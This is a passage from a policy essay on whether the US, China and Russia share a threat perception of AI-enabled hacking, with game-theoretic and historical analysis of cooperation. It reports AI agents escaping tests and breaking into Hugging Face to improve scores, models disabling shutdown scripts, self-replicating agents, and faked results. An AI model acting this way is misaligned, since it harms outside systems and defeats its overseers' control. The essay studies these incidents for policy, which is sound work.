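A sceptic could reply that the Hugging Face incident needs no diplomacy, because a company was careless and the law can punish carelessness. OpenAI's own timeline supports the charge of carelessness. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal system, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that somebody had taken over that system. The company repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Anthropic likewise regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how its models behave.

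American authorities have started to use their existing powers. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details in August and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how criminal and privacy law might apply in Australia. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an AI system hacks without being told to. A negligence claim or a safety regulation would avoid that problem.

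Domestic law is probably the best way to prevent these incidents, since only a laboratory's home government can inspect its testing arrangements. But it will not prevent all of them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will stop such incidents as agents improve. Domestic law is also least useful in the first days after a cross-border attack. Alabama can demand documents from OpenAI, but would have little hope of getting them from a laboratory in Hangzhou. Even Australia, a close American ally, waited almost three months to hear from an American company. The sceptic is right about the cause of these incidents, but a victim's government still has to decide how to respond before any court has established the cause.

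### How often, and how bad?

The known incidents do not give a reliable rate for how often AI systems hack without being told to. Anthropic's six break-ins are about one in 23,500 test runs, while the British institute recorded roughly one unsanctioned action for every six attempts. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, and the institute counted failed attempts on two particular challenges. METR has listed 44 cases of misbehaviour by agents from the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but the list includes faked results as well as escapes from tests.

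There have probably been more intrusions than are publicly known, since some victims noticed nothing and outsiders found the German wiki by searching the internet. Many people had only just begun to look, so the cluster of reports between July and September does not prove that intrusions were becoming more common. OpenAI does expect them to become more common. It also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym, but the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened in tests without those protections.

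The Hugging Face attack remains the most serious case on record, but the company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. Just Security describes the incidents as warnings that did little harm and that companies and governments can learn from. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR and Redwood investigators is less confident that another warning will come before something worse happens.

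The agents broke into Hugging Face only to get help with a test, so they had no reason to encrypt its files or shut it down. But an agent can do damage unintentionally. On July 4, a week before the break-in, OpenAI's agents overloaded one of the company's internal services until it stopped working. OpenAI lost some research time, but a similar outage at a hospital could delay treatment.

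## Do the United States, China and Russia see the same threat?

American and Chinese officials often describe the danger from AI misuse in similar terms. In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva. In July the chair of China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks that abuse AI, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

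Two governments can describe a threat in similar words but fear different actors. One may mean criminals from a third country, while the other means hackers from the first government's own country. To find out whether governments share a perception, one can check whether they name the same actors, whether they rank the danger similarly against their other fears, and whether they spend money or accept limits on themselves because of it. Spending money and accepting limits are the hardest of these to fake.

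### Whom each government names

American documents are vague about who is responsible for the threat. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House (2025) promised to stop "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology, which could mean fraudsters, terrorists or Chinese spies. The plan is more specific about foreign products. The White House wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to look for backdoors in "adversaries' AI systems" used in the American economy, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

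President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), distinguishes a little more. It mentions "external threats" to computer systems and "adversaries" who steal American inventions, without naming a country. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. Every intrusion it describes has a person behind it. The omission of uninstructed AI hacking is not surprising, because Trump signed the order more than a month before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

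The fullest Chinese statement is an essay on AI that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in the internet regulator's journal on September 13, 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. A summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), sets out the essay's six risks. Chen attributes them to "hostile forces" who spread political rumours, foreign intelligence agencies that harvest Chinese data, and "some countries and organisations" that can find software flaws in bulk, rather than to ordinary criminals.

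Chen and the conference chair therefore gave quite different lists of enemies within three months. Both had reason to, since Chen's ministry hunts foreign spies and a chair who wants other countries to cooperate will naturally mention terrorists. But Chen's essay is the better guide to what worries Chinese security agencies, because Chen wrote it for officials at home, who have to act on such priorities.

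China's technical regulators describe a threat closer to the one American companies have reported. The day after Chen's essay appeared, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, replaced its 2025 guidance with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It describes three ways AI endangers networks. Attackers can mount complex intrusions by giving instructions in ordinary language. Defences built on fixed rules may stop working. An AI agent pursuing a legitimate task may also start an attack on its own initiative, which in severe cases could cause widespread incidents without warning.

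TC260 adds that some models have escaped tests and broken into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee names no company, but the description fits the Hugging Face break-in. It also describes models disabling a shutdown script to keep working. The Chinese guidance is thus more explicit than Trump's order about AI hacking that nobody instructed.

The same guidance lists American export controls as a security risk. Under the heading of supply chains, it warns that "individual countries" use such controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. An American reader would probably see the controls as part of a trade dispute, or as a precaution against China's army.

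### Information security and cybersecurity

China and Russia also define "malicious use" more broadly than the United States does. American officials usually speak of cybersecurity, which means protecting computers, networks and the data on them. China and Russia prefer the term "information security", which also covers the effects of what people read and watch.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a television station and replaces the evening news with a fake video of a bank run. All three governments would call this an attack. If somebody instead posted the same video from their own account, without breaking into anything, an American prosecutor might investigate fraud, but a Chinese or Russian official could regard the video itself as a breach of national security. The official might regard a truthful video of a protest in the same way.

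Russia has brought resolutions on information security to the UN General Assembly since 1998. In 2011 it joined China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing a code of conduct under which states would help curb information that undermined other countries' "political, economic and social stability". The United States and its allies feared that governments would use such rules to justify censorship.

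Russia's Doctrine of Information Security, which President Putin approved in 2016, is just as broad. It first lists foreign states building up their ability to attack Russian networks for military purposes, then foreign intelligence services that use information to destabilise other countries, and terrorists and extremists who spread their ideas online. Computer crime, especially against banks, comes later. The doctrine predates any AI model that can hack, so it is evidence of how Moscow classifies threats, not of what it thinks about frontier AI.

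The difference would matter as soon as governments tried to agree on a list of people to keep away from frontier models. A list of "extremist groups" could include Russia's political opposition, because in 2021 a Moscow court banned the anti-corruption organisation of Alexei Navalny, Putin's best-known opponent, as extremist. The United States would be unlikely to help deny Navalny's colleagues an AI model. China's term "hostile forces" is even vaguer than "extremist groups".

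The American government also cares about content. The Action Plan says AI systems must be free from "ideological bias", and American experts worry about deepfakes too. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan's list of dangers from non-state actors names cyberattacks and then fabricated statements by politicians. Fraud with a cloned voice would probably be a safe subject for talks, because both governments already treat it as a crime, but they disagree about political speech.

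For Beijing, hacking and rumour can also be one problem. In September 2026 Calif, a small security company in California, demonstrated an AI-assisted worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, the app much of China uses for daily life. Calif did not release it, and WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since reduced the risk. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) connects the worm with the first two dangers on Chen's list. Anyone who controlled the accounts could steal private messages, and presumably also send false ones that appeared to come from the victims' friends.

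### What else each government fears

Chen lists political security first, then hacking, espionage, American technology controls, problems of social governance and the military use of AI. The order may not be a ranking, but political security also comes first in Chinese security doctrine generally. Thorbecke reads the essay the same way and points out that it does not mention human extinction, the subject of much American debate that month.

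Chen also calls AI a new arena for "strategic rivalry among major powers", in Cowhig's (2026) translation. TC260 makes promoting AI innovation its first priority, and treats preventing risks as both the starting point and the goal of governance. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks the Chinese government sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation. But Tse told AFP that the recent leaps in ability and the "warning shots" had made safety a higher priority, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Kevin Xu, a technology investor quoted in the same report, expects that AI agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns.

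In Washington, concern about AI hacking competes with the fear of losing the lead in AI to China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) explains that the plan treats American dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. The plan also acknowledges that the most powerful models may soon bring new national security risks, including cyberattacks. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praises the plan's proposals for testing these models. The June order gave hacking a much higher priority, though it opens by praising the removal of constraints on AI companies.

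In his remarks that autumn, President Trump gave more weight to the race with China. When reporters asked in September about American laboratories' calls for a coordinated slowdown, he said the United States was leading China and "frankly I want to keep it that way". At the Shenzhen talks in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bessent, who had promised the protocol on terrorists, has ranked China's progress as the chief risk.

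At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi asked countries to prevent the abuse and malicious use of AI, and to set up systems for early warning and emergency response. A government could support all of this because it worries about deepfakes, runaway agents or dissidents, so these requests don't show a particular fear of hackers. Xi made AI safety one of the four main parts of the speech, so the subject clearly matters, but the speech reveals little about how high a priority AI-equipped criminals are for Beijing.

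Each side also ranks the other's hacking high among its threats, and their accusations are sometimes nearly identical. The Americans look for backdoors in Chinese AI, while China's national vulnerability database has reported what it calls a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba responded by banning the product internally, according to Xiao. Washington has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds. Chen warned about foreign spies without mentioning China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies. For both governments, the other's intelligence service is an older and better-documented threat than criminals using AI agents.

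### Money and limits

Trump's June order gave American officials 30 days to prioritise defending military and civilian networks. They were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find software flaws together and coordinate the repairs. The order appropriated no money, and officials were to check whether existing grant programmes had funds available. These measures don't show whether Washington fears Chinese spies or extortionists more, because repairing a flaw keeps out both.

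American AI companies accepted only a light limit. Under a voluntary scheme set out in an executive order, they can give the government access to the models best at hacking for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A draft that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pressed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order says the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency, which itself hacks foreign targets, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The test is classified, so Beijing could not find out the threshold even if it wanted to adopt the same one.

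The same month, Washington imposed a much harsher limit on one company. An export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which in practice meant disabling them for everyone until July 1, as Csernatoni and Pawlak describe. This shows that the American government will hurt a leading American company to control who has access to a model that is good at hacking. But the directive restricted access by nationality, which is a poor way to stop criminals because it allows American ones access and excludes harmless foreigners. It makes more sense as a precaution against foreign governments.

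China already has some of the rules that the American order disclaims. Martin notes that companies must pass a government security review and register an AI service before they offer it to the public. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also has an article that calls for both closer monitoring of AI risks and state support for AI research. These legal duties impose costs on Chinese companies. But reviewing services offered to the public does little to stop a criminal who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

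Framework 3.0 deals with open models more directly, though it is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to judge companies against it. Wen's interviewer described it as setting red lines for the download and use of open-source models. TC260 recognises that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily check their safety rules.

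Beijing has nonetheless let its companies keep publishing model weights. Two months after the framework appeared, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that refused none of the British institute's hacking requests. Chinese officials must know that criminals can use such models, but they also have reasons to favour publication, since it spreads Chinese technology and may give China more influence over technical standards. On this evidence, neither government has put stopping AI-equipped criminals above the success of its own AI industry.

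Russia makes few of the top AI models, so it could endorse strict limits on them and give up very little. It would give up more by promising to arrest the ransomware gangs it shelters, and that promise would be much better evidence that it sees these criminals as a threat.

### What researchers on each side see

American and Chinese researchers agree more than their governments do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, tests models for seven kinds of danger, including cyber offence, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It sets a "yellow line" for each as an early warning and a "red line" for results it considers intolerable. In 2025 it tested Chinese and Western models, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

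That result was consistent with the early findings of Britain's AI Security Institute, but it is out of date now that models have solved the institute's hardest simulated network. The Shanghai figures cannot be compared directly with the British ones because the tasks and scoring differ. Even so, both programmes treat AI models' growing success at hacking as a danger regardless of who made the model.

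Researchers in China also described their fears to WIRED's Will Knight, who went to an AI conference in Beijing in the summer of 2026. Knight said on the magazine's August podcast that people there were worried about "exactly the same thing" as Americans, namely hackers misusing AI agents and the agents getting out of control. A professor at Fudan University in Shanghai was studying whether an agent could spread like a computer worm by finding a flaw in the next computer, breaking in and copying itself. Models did this with a little prompting. Other Chinese researchers worried that AI trading systems could set off a financial crash.

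These conversations don't show what the Chinese leadership thinks, and a safety conference attracts people who worry about safety. But the experts' concerns reach officials. The standards committee consulted research institutes and companies when it drafted Framework 3.0, and the framework's account of agents escaping from tests is close to what Knight heard. The two countries may also be converging on a technical definition of which models need special scrutiny. GCSP reports that the Chinese standards committee has a tier for models trained with around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that a draft American bill would use a comparable threshold.

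### How much do the perceptions overlap?

Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, makes the strongest claim for a shared view. Zheng argues that China and the United States have "highly overlapping threat perceptions" about non-state actors who misuse AI, so the problem is mainly technical rather than a matter of ideology or relative power. The two countries would only have to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from third parties, without restraining their own AI development.

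The same essay gives "differing threat perceptions" as one reason the first official AI talks between the two countries, in Geneva in 2024, produced nothing of substance. Zheng could fairly reply that those talks covered much more than criminals and terrorists. Zheng's claim does hold for what AI can do. Chen, TC260 and the drafters of Trump's order all believe that AI makes serious hacking easier. Like Chen's essay, a summary of the order by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that find unknown flaws and run complex operations with little human help.

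Zheng's conclusion that the problem is mainly technical is harder to accept. One of the three direct threats in the essay is "information manipulation", an area where the two governments disagree about what counts as a threat. Keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals would still require restraining AI development, because any criminal with enough computing power can use a published model. China would have to hold back some open-weight models, and the United States would have to accept firmer controls than a voluntary 30-day period.

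In *The Essential Convergence*, a report launched in Geneva in July 2026, the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group claims that many more countries agree. According to GCSP's description, governments with very different political systems have identified the same four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and loss of control over AI. The evidence includes Chinese and Emirati risk frameworks, Brazilian and South Korean laws, and bills in the US Congress, but Russia is not among the examples.

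This is good evidence that governments are writing similar rules, and shared rules for testing models or reporting incidents could be useful even between enemies. It is weaker evidence of a common enemy. The example given for cyber escalation is hostile states using frontier models to automate attacks, so Washington and Beijing could both put it at the top of their lists while each has the other in mind. Mass persuasion has a similar problem, since one government may see propaganda where another sees a free press.

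Uninstructed AI hacking is the closest thing to a threat that the United States and China see the same way. TC260 describes it in detail, American companies have admitted to it, and Washington announced a channel for AI incidents after the September summit. A government can worry about it without accusing its rival of ordering the attack or deciding whether a dissident is an extremist. Yet China still suspects American motives. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that both powers were developing a "more realistic and shared understanding" of AI risks, but that China feared the United States would use "security" to restrict Chinese technology. When American laboratories called for slower development that September, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

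## When does a common threat lead rivals to cooperate?

Two governments can fear the same hackers without helping each other against them. Rivals have sometimes joined forces against a common danger, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany, but at other times they have kept competing while the danger grew. Political scientists have argued for decades about why rivals cooperate in some cases and not others. Most of their theories concern threats from other states, so they need some adjustment before they apply to criminals or AI agents.

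### Which threat is greater?

*Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) argues that countries band together against whichever state is most threatening, rather than whichever is strongest, as an older theory holds. How threatening a state is depends on its power, how near it is, how well it can attack and what it seems to intend. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union united against Germany because its aggression had made it more dangerous, even though together they outspent it on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1.

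Walt tested his theory on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, but the same factors can describe a ransomware gang. Its intentions are plainly hostile, AI improves its ability to attack, and distance hardly matters online. But it has very little power overall, and Washington and Beijing probably still see each other as the greater threat. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect anything like an alliance against criminals, though rivals can still exchange a warning without becoming allies.

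A coalition may break up even when its members fear the same enemy. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thinks fear holds coalitions together better than the hope of gain, yet three coalitions against Napoleon broke up before his defeat. Their members had conflicting aims, and some left the fighting to others.

### The fear of being exploited

No authority above states can make them keep their promises, so each has to consider what happens if it cooperates and the other does not. Jervis compares two situations. In a "stag hunt", hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but one who runs after a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. They all prefer the stag, so they will cooperate if they trust one another. In a "prisoner's dilemma", both sides would be better off if neither cheated, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so trust is not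 enough to make them cooperate.

In either situation, according to Jervis, cooperation is more likely when being cheated would do a state little harm and a breakdown would do both sides great harm. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, which favours small steps. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, similarly recommends limited exchanges that let each government test the other without exposing much.

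The "security dilemma" in Jervis's title is that a state's efforts to protect itself often make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to guard its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade. The problem nearly disappears when defensive weapons are easy to tell from offensive ones, as with a line of forts, which cannot occupy a neighbour's territory.

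A software repair is a little like a fort, since it cannot be used to break into anything. But repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so a foreign government that sees only the search cannot tell which will follow. Jervis also observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A zero-day exploit is such a weapon, because it loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw.

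Adopting defences may not reassure a rival. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that when defence has the advantage, every state has reason to adopt defensive weapons, so adopting them reveals little about a state's motives. If AI eventually makes networks much easier to protect, China and the United States will both protect their own, whether or not they intend to attack each other's.

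### Who gains more?

A government may also refuse a bargain that would benefit it if its rival would benefit more. Grieco (1988) makes this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, a defense of realism, the school of thought that sees international politics mainly as a struggle for security and power. He argues that states care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival, as well as their own gains, because a partner may later become an enemy.

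Grieco expresses a state's concern about relative gains as a formula, U = V − k(W − V). Here U is the deal's value to the state, V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) uses an example to show that, under this formula, relative gains can make cooperation harder without ruling it out, a less pessimistic conclusion than Grieco's own. One state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. Grieco's general rule is that the state will refuse because its partner gains more. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, just above zero, so the state accepts.

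Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate to see its ally gain more, but will accept this if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. That helps to explain the wartime alliance against Germany. It gives less reason to expect cooperation against hackers, because no known criminal group could destroy the United States or China, and both can tolerate a good deal of extortion.

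*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argues that relative gains matter much less when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and even less when there are more than two competitors. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal), Grieco replies that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of answering it. *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) also disputes Snidal's claim about the number of competitors. That dispute hardly matters for frontier AI, because two countries develop most of the leading models and Snidal agrees that relative gains impede cooperation between two rivals.

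### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each sometimes discover that a gang is about to attack the other. A state that shares its warning gains s, because its rival may stop a gang that would later have attacked the sharer too. The rival gains r, the harm it avoids. The sharer also loses c, perhaps because the warning reveals how its spies watch the gang. Let s = 1, r = 3 and c = 2, which are illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

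| What the two states do | American payoff | American payoff minus half of China's |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Only the United States shares | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 |
| Only China shares | 3 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. If China shares, the United States gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If China withholds, the United States gets 0 by withholding and −1 by sharing. China faces the same choice, so in a single round both withhold and get 0, although each would get 2 if both shared.

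Repetition can change this. Suppose each state shares until the other withholds, after which cooperation ends for good. Let w be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to a state today. A government has a low w if it is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will survive until the next warning. Continued sharing is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − w). Withholding brings 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore lasts if 2/(1 − w) is at least 3, which requires w to be at least 1/3.

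The right-hand column adds relative gains by subtracting half the rival's payoff from each state's own, equivalent to k = 1 in Grieco's formula. Each state now gets only 1 a round when both share, but 3.5 when it withholds and its rival shares. Cooperation lasts only if 1/(1 − w) is at least 3.5, so the threshold for w rises to about 0.71. A government that expects a quarrel over Taiwan or trade to end the exchange within a year or two might meet the original threshold but not the higher one.

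Rivals can share a warning more easily when it helps to stop a threat to both, such as an AI agent spreading through software that both countries use. Suppose the warning is worth s = 3 to the sharer and r = 3 to its rival, and the sharer loses c = 1 by sending it. The sharer gains 3 − 1 = 2 whatever its rival does, so it shares unprompted. If it also subtracts a fraction f of its rival's gain from its own, sharing is worth 2 − 3f, which is positive as long as f is below 2/3. This is Snidal's point about situations that are not prisoner's dilemmas. Neither government has to trust the other or threaten to stop sharing.

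The example assumes that each state can see whether the other has shared. In practice, a government that knew nothing about an attack looks the same as one that knew and kept quiet. A rule that ends cooperation after one failure to share could therefore end it by mistake.

### Safety arbitrage as a weakest-link problem

Besides exchanging warnings, rivals could agree to make their AI models harder to misuse. The difficulty is what Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection, calls "safety arbitrage", which means choosing the least restricted model available in any country for a harmful purpose. If an American model refuses a criminal's request, the criminal can use Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused no requests in the British tests.

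*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) provides a way to analyse when a common threat leads rivals to cooperate. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to supply it. Economists had usually assumed that its total supply was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts (the weakest-link case), as when each person looks after one link of a chain, and sometimes only the largest does (the best-shot case).

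Safeguards on AI models are close to the weakest-link case. If one country's models block 90% of hacking requests and another's equally capable models block none, criminals will use the second country's models. Raising the first country's rate to 99% would make little difference. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies Hirshleifer's reasoning to computer systems and finds that in weakest-link cases nobody has reason to exceed the effort of the party that cares least.

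The comparison is not exact, because safeguards on the best models still delay attackers by some months, until other models catch up. The weakest-link problem applies only among models capable enough for the attack, and many extortionists do not need the best model.

Hirshleifer predicted that the shortfall in a public good would tend to be smaller in the weakest-link case than in the ordinary one, because someone who neglects their link cannot rely on the others to make up for it. In the best-shot case, the shortfall would tend to be larger than in the ordinary one. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions in experiments. Finding software flaws is closer to the best-shot case. One company's discovery can protect many others, so each government has reason to wait for somebody else to do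 the work.

Varian also shows that the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost determines how safe the whole system is. If strict safeguards would cost China more than the United States, for example because they limit the open release of models, the common level of safety will be the lower one that suits China. Adding more parties with different costs makes the system even less reliable. Zheng Lefeng similarly argues in the Brookings collection that an agreement between the two countries alone would leave criminals free to use the least regulated systems elsewhere.

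Cooperation is harder when nobody knows how much effort is needed. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports laboratory games in which groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty was especially harmful in the weakest-link version, where nobody could compensate for a low contributor. Governments face similar uncertainty because they do not know how strict a model's safeguards must be to stop a determined criminal.

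Chan proposes common safety guidelines for hacking and for chemical and biological uses of AI. Varian's analysis supports a common minimum, because two parties who are each willing to match the other's effort can get stuck at a low level as easily as a high one. If one moves first and the other can see its effort, they settle at the highest level the less willing party would accept. American companies could therefore encourage Chinese companies to strengthen their safeguards by making their own easy to check, but only up to the level Beijing wants anyway.

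### Nuclear accidents and weapon locks

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while each aimed thousands of weapons at the other. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), negotiators discussing limits on nuclear arms found that both sides worried about accidental war, and set up a separate working group on it. In the resulting agreement, each country promised to guard its own weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and to announce missile launches that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

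The agreement has no end date and called for the United States and the Soviet Union to use their hotline for urgent messages. They had opened the hotline in 1963 and first used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and it was still in place in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. In 1988 they signed another agreement, to notify each other of missile launches. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but its foreign ministry promised to keep giving notice of launches.

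The United States had already given the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). These locks prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authority, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Any lock the Soviets installed made an accident less likely, so the United States could benefit without inspecting Soviet warheads. As in the second set of numbers in the worked example, the country that shared gained a lot and gave up little.

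The arrangements outlasted détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. Walt notes that détente collapsed as each side accused the other of exploiting it. But neither government could gain from an accidental nuclear war, and a launch notice reveals little that the other side's radar would not soon detect.

More ambitious cooperation has been easier to break off. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that helped bring experts from both countries to the centre that July. Such a centre needs officials to keep visiting and funding it, whereas a government can send a launch notice even during a dispute.

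### Patrols against Somali pirates

By 2008, Somali pirates were hijacking ships of many nationalities on one of the world's main trade routes. In June the UN Security Council, including China, Russia and the United States, voted to authorise navies to pursue the pirates into Somali waters. Russian and Chinese warships arrived over the following months, alongside American and European ones.

China ran its own escorts rather than put its ships under American command. Officers from the navies met in Bahrain to exchange information about pirates and avoid getting in each other's way. From 2012, China, India and Japan coordinated their convoy timetables to give merchant ships more regular protection. Also in 2012, the American and Chinese navies held a joint anti-piracy exercise.

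Attacks by Somali pirates fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, according to the International Maritime Bureau. Naval patrols were only part of the reason, because shipowners had also hired armed guards and made their ships harder to board. The drop therefore does not show how much cooperation between navies achieved.

Piracy was an easy subject for these navies to cooperate on. No major power was using Somali pirates against another, and reporting a pirate boat's position gave rivals little help in attacking the navy that reported it. Everyone could also see whether a promised warship had arrived. China did gain relative to its rivals, because its navy learned to operate far from home, and in 2017 it opened its first overseas base, in Djibouti, a few miles from an American one. The United States evidently wanted piracy suppressed enough to tolerate the patrols that helped China make these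 gains.

Success then weakened the effort. NATO ended its mission in 2016, and the Security Council's authorisation lapsed in 2022 after Somalia objected to renewing it. Pirates began hijacking large ships again in late 2023.

### Counterterrorism after September 2001

Cooperation against terrorism began with much more enthusiasm. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously required every state to freeze terrorists' money and deny them refuge. Russia gave the United States intelligence on Afghanistan and accepted American bases in Central Asia, which helped the Americans and their Afghan allies drive the Taliban from power by the end of the year. In 2002 the United States designated the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, a terrorist organisation, as China had wanted.

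The broad partnership did not last. The bases began to look like a permanent American foothold, and in 2005 Russia, China and four Central Asian states called for a date to close them. The governments also disagreed about who was a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the Uyghur group from one of its terrorist lists because for more than a decade it had seen no credible evidence that the group still existed. By then China was detaining Uyghurs on a huge scale in the name of counterterrorism. Chan describes past cooperation between the United States and China on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs as limited.

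Warnings about particular attacks have lasted longer than broader cooperation. In 2017 President Putin thanked President Trump for CIA information that helped to stop a bombing in St Petersburg. In March 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Since 2015 an American directive has required intelligence agencies to warn the intended victims of a killing, including foreigners, with some exceptions. Giving a warning usually does the agency little harm if it can hide its source, and warning Russia also helps the United States against the Islamic State, a shared enemy.

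Distrust can still make a rival's warning ineffective. In March 2024, Putin publicly dismissed American warnings of an attack as an attempt to intimidate Russians. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. In 2011, Russia warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother two years later. The FBI found no link to terrorism and said Russia did not answer its requests for more information.

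### Which conditions does AI-enabled hacking meet?

Rivals cooperated most reliably in these cases when neither side had a use for the common enemy. Pirates and nuclear accidents met that condition throughout, but terrorism met it only until governments began to argue about who counted as a terrorist. Uninstructed AI hacking meets it best, since no government can steer it. Independent criminals meet it where governments want them caught, which is doubtful in Russia's case. Proxies do not meet it. Qi adds that the state and non-state worlds overlap, since companies, researchers and individual developers often work between the two, so it may be unclear whether a particular group meets the condition.

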